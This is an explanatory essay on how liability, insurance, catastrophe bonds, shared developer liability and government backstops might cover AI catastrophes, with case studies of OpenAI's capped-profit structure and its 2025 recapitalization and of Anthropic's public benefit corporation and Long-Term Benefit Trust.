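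The other reactor owners have never had to pay for an accident. The most expensive one so far, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers had money ready for evacuated families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave. Some families sent back what they hadn't spent. The last of the lawsuits ended in 2003.

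### A subsidy and a guarantee

Critics call the act a hidden subsidy, because the cap saves nuclear companies from insuring against the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters answer that it guarantees victims a fund that ordinary lawsuits might not produce, or might produce much more slowly.

Which of them is right depends partly on how rich the owner is. If a company with $5 billion in assets caused the $20 billion accident, victims could recover at most $5 billion plus the insurance under ordinary law, but would receive $16.3 billion under Price-Anderson. If the company had $50 billion, victims could in principle recover the full $20 billion under ordinary law, and the cap would cost them $3.7 billion unless Congress made up the difference.

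The critics have the better argument about deterrence. Under ordinary law, the smaller company could lose all $5 billion. Under the act, if it owned one reactor, it would owe about $166 million, and the owners of the other 94 would pay the rest of the shared layer. It would also lose the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but that reason would exist without any liability law. The act therefore spreads the cost of an accident well but relies mostly on inspectors to prevent one. The other owners also have a reason to want the company to be careful, which one of the AI proposals tries to use.

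SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported for a time, would have given AI developers relief from liability without any fund in return.

### Fukushima, where liability had no cap

Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) became liable for all the damage. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion.

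TEPCO could not pay that much. In 2011 the Japanese government set up a fund that advances the company the money for compensation, and in 2012 it took a controlling stake in TEPCO. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities are repaying the advances over decades, so electricity customers bear much of the cost. The state charges no interest on the advances, so taxpayers bear the interest cost. TEPCO's shares lost most of their value, but the government kept the company in business, and its old shareholders still owned part of it.

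Unlimited liability therefore didn't make the company pay for all the damage, or even wipe out its shareholders' investment. Victims got compensation because the government chose to provide the money. For an accident at three reactors on one American site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of the Fukushima damage. If the damage exceeded that cap, Congress, like the Japanese government, would have to decide whether to provide the rest.

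### What insurers will cover for AI

AI has no equivalent of the nuclear pool, and developers have struggled to buy even ordinary insurance. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before listing its shares, Anthropic warns that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also says its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

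Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance has already fallen short without a catastrophe, when it did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

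OpenAI reportedly had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in late 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That would pay less than a sixth of the $2 billion owed to the victims of the invented water company accident. It is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout thought a single company might be able to insure.

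OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can set money aside and buy some protection from other insurers. But the money in it is still the developer's own, so a captive alone does little for victims whose losses exceed what the developer has.

Insurers are also becoming less willing to cover businesses that use AI. A standard clause that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied this year to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so even an unfounded accusation could remove cover. But insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may still cover it. AIG has said it has no current plans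 to use the clause it filed. Businesses can also generally still insure against injuries and physical damage caused by faulty AI, which are the harms that matter most in a catastrophe.

The exclusions matter more because developers pass so much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous 12 months of fees, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. A water company that paid $1 million a year for an AI agent could recover at most $1 million under its contract if the agent poisoned the supply. The people who drank the water could still sue OpenAI, because they never signed that contract.

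CSIS gives several reasons for the insurers' retreat. Insurers have no typical loss on which to base a price. One chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost roughly 2.5 million times as much. Insurers usually can't see how a customer uses AI or whether its safeguards exist. They also rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year, but a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day.

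For this last reason, CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. Reactors are in known locations, a single agency inspects them, and an accident at one plant does its damage in one region. AI models run inside millions of business processes. That is a serious problem for insuring the users of AI, but less so for insuring its developers, who are few, rich and easy to find. All three proposals below start with the developers.

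### Catastrophe bonds

Insurance companies have limited money of their own, so they pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell them too. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a disaster that meets the contract's definition occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back at the end of the bond's term.

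The fund holds the money from the start, so a developer's bankruptcy doesn't affect it, but the arrangement is expensive. On the article's assumptions, investors can expect to lose an average of 2 percent of the fund each year, and would want another 8 to 12 percent, four to six times the expected loss, for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer therefore pays 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

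Five of the world's richest start-ups and technology companies would then together have no more cover than one American nuclear plant has in its first layer. AI Frontiers estimates that the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory. That would pay for the water company accident, but not for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, let alone a pandemic.

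The bonds are also meant to make developers more careful. An independent index would rate each developer's safety practices, and those with better ratings would pay investors less. The saving would be small at first. A developer with $100 million of cover would save only $4 million a year if the rate it pays investors fell from 14 percent to 10 percent. The audits behind the index might do more good than the discount, since developers would have to reveal information they can now keep private.

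A bond's terms also have to define what counts as a disaster. A bond that pays out only after a court verdict would be accurate but could leave victims waiting for years. One that pays when an AI system takes control of more than a set amount of computing power would be much faster, but the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage, might have triggered it. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. Because payment wouldn't depend on which company was to blame, this would avoid arguments over fault but give each company less reason to worry about its own mistakes.

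Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes seldom bring down the stock market. An AI disaster probably would bring down at least technology shares, so investors would lose money on a bond covering AI disasters just when their other holdings were falling. Some might offset this risk by also betting against technology shares. According to the article, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could also mean that investors distrusted the contract or didn't want more exposure to technology.

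Bond prices could never reflect the chance of human extinction. Investors have no reason to ask for a higher return to cover a risk that would kill them if it came about, and shareholders have no reason to pay more for a company that makes extinction less likely.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman would get much larger sums from the developers themselves. When an insurance company fails in the United States, the other insurers in the state usually have to pay its customers' claims, up to a limit. His proposal, which he calls shared residual liability, would make the other frontier developers pay whatever damages a bankrupt developer could not.

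With five developers worth $1 trillion each, a catastrophe that cost $3 trillion would take everything from the one that caused it and $500 billion from each of the others, and the victims would be paid in full. A $16 trillion disaster, as costly as the coronavirus pandemic was for the United States, would bankrupt all five and leave more than two thirds of the damage unpaid. Victims might receive even less than these figures suggest, because an AI catastrophe might make every developer's shares collapse before the pool paid out, whereas a reactor accident in Ohio doesn't stop a plant in Texas from selling electricity.

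The developer that caused the harm would lose no more than it does now, but its rivals would stand to lose more. Friedman hopes that this would lead them to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on standards. In the case of the hypothetical company with a 2 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, shareholders would pay at most $12 billion for a precaution that halves the risk but costs $100 billion. If the catastrophe would also ruin four rivals worth $1 trillion each, the precaution would be worth another $10 billion to each of them, or $52 billion in all. With nine such rivals, the total would be $102 billion, just enough to justify the precaution. The ten companies would still have to agree on who paid, and each would be better off if the others did.

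It is less clear that shared liability would slow a race. Under ordinary liability, a company can protect its assets by slowing down. Under Friedman's rule, it would lose those assets in a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt everyone, even if it had slowed down, like the shared loss in Tan's model. Companies would have a stronger reason to agree to slow down together, but a weaker reason to slow down alone. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether they can reach agreements and trust each other to keep them.

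American competition law might prevent AI companies from making safety agreements. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine ones, but would write an exemption into the statute to be sure. However, companies allowed to meet to discuss delaying a release could also discuss prices or how to keep out new competitors. Judges would have trouble distinguishing a genuine safety standard from an attempt to exclude competitors when only the largest companies could afford to comply.

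Friedman would base each company's share on how risky it is, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American banks pay for deposit insurance in a similar way. But these inputs mostly measure a company's size. Two developers of the same size would pay the same share even if only one tested its models properly. Measuring risk better would require the kind of safety rating that the bonds also depend on.

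Friedman also considers whether the company at fault should have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay. That rule gives the company the most reason to be careful, but bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous owner buy its technology and hire its staff. He suggests that rivals might sometimes pay earlier, perhaps through a loan that the company at fault would have to repay. A developer that expected such a rescue would have less to fear from an accident.

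These proposals work only if courts find developers liable. If victims rarely won, or if a law like SB 3444 blocked their claims, other developers would have no unpaid damages to share.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Only governments can raise more money than the whole AI industry. In practice they act as insurers of last resort, because few could refuse to help disaster victims or let an essential industry collapse. Developers currently pay nothing for that protection, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging them for it.

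Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join a government scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover the damages from a catastrophe, and the fee would depend on the model's expected harm. A correctly set fee would fully correct the developer's incentive. The hypothetical company worth $1 trillion could not pay $49 trillion of the damages from a $50 trillion catastrophe, so at a 2 percent risk the fee for the unpaid part would be $980 billion. The shareholders' expected result would fall from a gain of $176 billion to a loss of $804 billion, the same as society's, and they would drop the project. If they had already decided to go ahead, a precaution that halved the risk would save them $490 billion in fees, so they would be willing to pay $100 billion for it.

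The fee also has an advantage in a race, because only the company that trains the model pays. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, it doesn't depend on a near miss happening first. But setting the fee requires somebody to know the risk. Trout points out that the American government used to charge nuclear operators for its own cover at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely.

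He would set the price by surveying experts every year, including the developers' own. There is no record of past catastrophes to check their answers against, so he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method designed to reward honesty. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. The method pays more for answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. If respondents expected 15 percent of their colleagues to put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent did, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. Experts who hold an unusual view tend to think it is more common than other people do, so they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others are honest too.

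Developers have a reason to lie, since a low estimate of their risk could save them billions. Trout suggests that the government ignore a company's own answers when it calculates that company's fee. The company would then gain nothing by playing down its own risk, and might prefer that its rivals pay more. Developers could still collude to give low estimates for everyone. Trout would fine them heavily for this, reward employees who reported it, and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered company staff.

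Experts who answer honestly can still all be wrong. The survey method rewards them for saying what they believe, so they would earn a bonus even for an error that most of them share. The results also depend on the questions. Trout gives the example of asking how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a certain amount of computing power. If the survey asked only that, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one that used the same amount of computing power. Trout finds much the same fault in the nuclear fees.

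Some of the money would go to safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money when several of them backed the same project. Under the usual matching formula, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra, while a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million. This favors research that helps the whole industry, but it also gives a company a reason to pose as several donors.

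CSIS also wants a federal backstop, mainly to keep insurance available so that American businesses keep adopting AI. Congress would prepare it in stages and model it partly on Price-Anderson. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and license independent organisations to check companies' safety practices, so that insurers would not have to guess at the risks. The order matters because a backstop that charged careful and careless companies the same would encourage more use of AI without making it safer.

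A government could probably borrow enough to compensate people for a disaster costing several trillion dollars, though taxpayers would pay the difference if the fees had been too low. It could not compensate anyone for human extinction, as Trout acknowledges. But developers would pay the fee before training a model, so the fee could still discourage them from risking extinction.

The fee for a training run would then depend almost entirely on very small probabilities. If each life is valued at $10 million and only Americans are counted, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $3.4 billion. A chance of one in 10,000 would add $340 billion, and a 1 percent chance would add $34 trillion, which no company could pay. If experts settled on a figure near the top of that range, the insurance scheme would effectively ban training the model, although neither voters nor Congress had decided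 to do so.

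## OpenAI's cap on investor profits, 2019 to 2025

Liability rules, insurance pools and government fees are meant to make developers bear more of the losses they cause. In 2019 OpenAI instead limited what its investors could gain. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money.

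### How the cap worked

The first investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any further profit would belong to the nonprofit. Employees held capped stakes too. OpenAI (2019) negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected later investors to get lower multiples as the company made progress.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns, a term highlighted in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those directors could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

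TechCrunch pointed out at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. Suppose her $10 million entitled her to 1 percent of the company's total payouts.

| | Company pays out | She gets, without a cap | She gets, with the cap | Nonprofit gets from her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest success | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Huge success | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
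| Catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The cap matters only in the huge success, where it moves $9 billion from her to the nonprofit. In the catastrophe, she loses her $10 million with or without the cap, and limited liability protects the rest of her wealth even if the company has done $50 trillion of harm. The victims can't claim the nonprofit's $9 billion, because the nonprofit gets that money only if the venture succeeds.

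### Which gambles the cap discouraged

A cap can still affect how much risk an investor wants the company to take. Suppose the company can follow a careful plan with a 50 percent chance of paying out $80 billion, or a bold plan with a 10 percent chance of paying out $1 trillion. If either plan fails, it pays nothing. Without a cap, the investor's 1 percent is worth $400 million on average under the careful plan and $1 billion under the bold one. If her payout is capped at $1 billion, the careful plan is still worth $400 million to her, but the bold plan is worth only $100 million, so she prefers the careful one.

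The cap does not affect an investor's choice between plans if her returns would stay below it. If an investor with a 1 percent share is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $40 billion and a 30 percent chance of $80 billion, she expects $200 million from the first and $240 million from the second. She will prefer the riskier plan with or without a cap, regardless of how a failure would affect other people.

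The effect is strongest on investors who have already reached their caps. Ordinary shareholders of the hypothetical $1 trillion company would expect to gain $176 billion from its project, despite the 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If investors' capped claims already totaled the full $1 trillion, they would get none of the $200 billion gain from success but could still lose everything, so they would expect to lose $20 billion and would oppose the project. They still would not pay for the $100 billion precaution, because halving the risk would be worth only $10 billion to them, compared with $12 billion to ordinary shareholders.

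Gains above the cap go to the nonprofit, however. In this example it would have a 98 percent chance of receiving $200 billion, and it would lose no money if the project failed, because all of the existing $1 trillion belongs to investors. A charity that looked only at its own finances would favor the gamble more than any investor would. OpenAI's structure therefore depended on directors who cared more about the mission than about the charity's income, though they had no personal claim on that income.

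### How the caps changed

A hundredfold return is a very high limit. An investor who buys into a company worth $3 billion reaches it only when the company is worth $300 billion, or more if new shares dilute the investor's stake. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, was asked about the cap at the trial of his lawsuit against the company. He said it depended on how high the cap was, and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point" (Fortune, 2026).

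Microsoft, the biggest investor, had a lower multiple than first-round investors. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). It was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) cites planning documents disclosed in court that put Microsoft's target at $92 billion, about seven times its investment.

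California Insider reports that the cap was due to rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025. Even without inflation, a $92 billion cap would grow to about $190 billion after four years and $570 billion after ten. A cap that grows this fast limits an investor only if the company becomes extremely profitable soon or keeps growing faster than the cap.

*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist, says that OpenAI never acknowledged the annual increase in its profit cap. The post says it is more accurate to describe OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors than as a "capped-profit company".

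### The 2025 recapitalization

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. Nearly all the directors have since been replaced. In 2024 Altman planned for the nonprofit to give up control of the company in exchange for a large block of shares. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* describes how, in May 2025, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in charge but still remove the caps. By then investors had made tens of billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring, and a round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank required OpenAI to complete it by the end of the year.

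OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025 that its business had become OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Investors and staff exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26 percent, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Altman reportedly took no shares.

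The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI as a whole was worth roughly $500 billion. Microsoft's stake was already worth more than its old target, even with the target's first 20 percent increase included. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

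The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company would then be worth at least $5 trillion. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the foundation would receive.

If the investor in the table received 1 percent of the ordinary shares in the exchange, her stake would now be worth the full $10 billion at a company value of $1 trillion. She would have the same reason as any other shareholder to prefer the bold plan.

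### What Delaware and California required

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court and had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

The conditions mainly concern control. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee may not consider competitors or market timing, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

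The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The state can then hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. These rules matter more now that the foundation owns ordinary shares. If it held 26 percent of the hypothetical company, it would expect to gain about $46 billion from the project that carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and the directors would have to disregard that money.

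The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, attacked the financial terms but thought the control rights were better than he had expected. He considers those rights more important than the foundation's share of the profits, provided they last and the directors use them well. He doubts that anyone could follow the ban on commercial considerations perfectly.

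His larger worry is that the same people run both organisations. When the deal closed, the two boards were identical except for Kolter, and OpenAI had a year to find one more foundation director who was not on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That is not quite fair to the directors who fired Altman in 2023, though his reinstatement may have made their successors less willing to challenge the company.

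### How much the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI argues that it needed far more capital than investors would provide under the old structure, and that the exchange gave the nonprofit a fortune it could use before AGI arrived. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called the foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever and said the foundation's shares would be worth more as the company succeeded.

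Critics answer that the nonprofit already owned something more valuable, the right to all profits above the caps. Mowshowitz estimates that it lost more than $250 billion and thinks one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. He cites financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that investors' caps totaled about $272 billion. We can use that figure to compare the two arrangements if we ignore the warrant and money raised after the estimate.

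| The company is eventually worth | Nonprofit's share under the caps | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares if the company ends up worth less than about $368 billion, and worse if it is worth more. In the exchange, the nonprofit gave up most of the extreme gains for a more reliable income.

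Mowshowitz's higher figure, a loss of more than $500 billion, would require OpenAI to be worth more than the $500 billion at which investors valued it. At that price, the nonprofit's new shares were worth $130 billion, so it could have lost at most $370 billion, even if the caps had left investors with nothing. The investors' price was an average over many possible futures. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, which averages to $500 billion. The nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $728 billion in the first case and nothing in the second, or $364 billion on average. Exchanging it for the new shares would have lost the nonprofit $234 billion, which is close to Mowshowitz's lower figure.

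The rising caps support OpenAI's case. If every investor's cap had grown by 20 percent a year for ten years, the total would have reached almost $1.7 trillion. The nonprofit would then be better off with 26 percent of the shares unless the company was worth more than about $2.3 trillion. It isn't clear that every investor had a clause raising its cap, so the break-even point probably lies between the figure for fixed caps and $2.3 trillion.

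The answer therefore depends on how likely an enormous success is, and OpenAI used to sound confident of one. In 2019 it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If that forecast was right, the nonprofit gave up a huge sum. Some critics have used even larger numbers, including an estimate, based on the economist Anton Korinek's work, that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Mowshowitz repeats this figure but calls the calculation "deeply silly".

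He also argues that OpenAI didn't have to lift the caps of people who had already invested, because it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the old agreements alone. The company risked having to return some money if it didn't restructure, but investors who had bought in at valuations under $200 billion had little reason to ask for a refund when their stakes were worth far more. This argument is good for the older investors but weaker for any money that investors had promised on condition of a restructuring and not yet paid.

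Removing the caps also moved future gains from a charity to private owners. People who find the split unfair would dislike this even if the foundation had received a fair price.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. He also sued Microsoft for assisting them. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that by the end of the trial he wanted up to $134 billion in damages for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Damages of that size would have roughly doubled what the foundation received in the exchange.

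On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said that substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

The verdict form, published by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so the case left open whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their duties to the charity. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt overstated the verdict when he told the Daily Journal that the jurors had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal, though the judge suggested he would struggle to win, according to Fortune (2026).

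### The foundation's money and the stock market listing

In October 2025 the foundation promised to spend $25 billion, about a fifth of its stake, on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, but it set no deadline. The Next Web reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and could not name any grants it had made. OpenAI had already announced the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million fund for community projects and nonprofits, so Nadella is not the best witness on this. Still, he ran OpenAI's largest shareholder and had apparently seen little of the work of the charity that controlled OpenAI.

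OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Nearly all of that must be OpenAI shares, so the foundation will probably have to sell some of them to spend $25 billion. It could do so without losing control of OpenAI, which depends on a separate class of shares. But the foundation would be a poor source of compensation after a disaster that OpenAI caused, because its shares would collapse in value.

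A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about the apocalypse than about present concerns.

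Money may also have played a part. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. It now wants up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and plans to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Investors had reportedly paid in $11 billion of this by early November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

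At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $325 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted it. Bringing back the original cap of 100 times would not restrain the new investors, because they would reach it only if OpenAI were worth $125 trillion, about what the world produces in a year. To affect their decisions, a cap would have to be closer to the seven times that Microsoft accepted, and it would have to stay at that level.

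## Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust, before and after its stock market listing

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, does not cap what its investors can earn. It tries to restrain the pursuit of profit through the way its directors are chosen and the duties they owe. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025, and trustees with no financial stake choose most of its board. In November 2026 it listed its shares on Nasdaq and shifted some power from the trustees to its founders.

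The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and brought the company about $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion. The share counts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), adjusted for a late increase in the size of the sale, give a lower value at $83 a share of about $1.1 trillion for the shares outstanding, or $1.3 trillion with options and unvested stock awards.

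### What Delaware law asks of directors

In an ordinary company, directors who turn down money for the public's sake may be breaking the law. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

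Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of companies that choose this status to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The 2021 version, which Willison (2026) quotes, committed it instead to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity."

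The statute gives no weights for this balance, and in practice the law permits directors to put safety first but seldom forces them to. The hypothetical company's project, with its 2 percent chance of catastrophe, had an expected gain of $176 billion for shareholders and an expected loss of $804 billion for society. A director of a public benefit corporation could turn it down without breaching her duty, but she could probably approve it too. The law protects her if her decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Society could expect to gain from the project if the chance of catastrophe were below about 0.4 percent, so a director who honestly put it at 0.1 percent would have a good defence, even if most experts put it at 2 percent.

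Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when deciding on this balance. Anthropic's founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a release added $200 billion to the company's value, each founder would gain about $3.6 billion, and the founders on the board could still vote for the release.

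Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would have been worth about $20 billion at Anthropic's listing price. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so the listing made these lawsuits far easier to bring. Twenty shareholders with $100,000 each could now qualify together. Under the usual rules for suits on a company's behalf, they would have to own the shares before the decision they objected to. They would also have to overcome the directors' protection. Even if they won, they would be unlikely to get money from the directors personally, because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for mistakes that aren't disloyal or in bad faith, and a failure to balance normally counts as neither.

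Someone who might die in a catastrophe but owns no stock has no claim under public benefit corporation law. Under the statute, directors must consider the interests of such people but owe them no duty. They can still sue the company under ordinary tort law after it harms them.

A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its stated benefit and the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring them and assesses the results. The company doesn't have to publish the report or obtain outside certification. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. He also wants the company to file a second kind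 of report, on risks to the public.

Delaware's public benefit statute lets companies give up the status without a special vote. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent, but had dropped the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change from state records more than a year later. Dropping the status would be harder for Anthropic because changes to its structure need agreement from several groups (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

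### Trustees who choose directors

In most public benefit corporations, shareholders elect the whole board and can choose directors who will always favour profit. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to prevent this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal and has no particular beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission.

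Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. If the trustees neglect their purpose, Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. As a further safeguard for investors, the trust agreement allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues expected the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful.

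The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who goes through the October filing in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four made a career in AI safety. They may still be good at judging whether executives are telling them the truth, which a board needs as much as technical knowledge.

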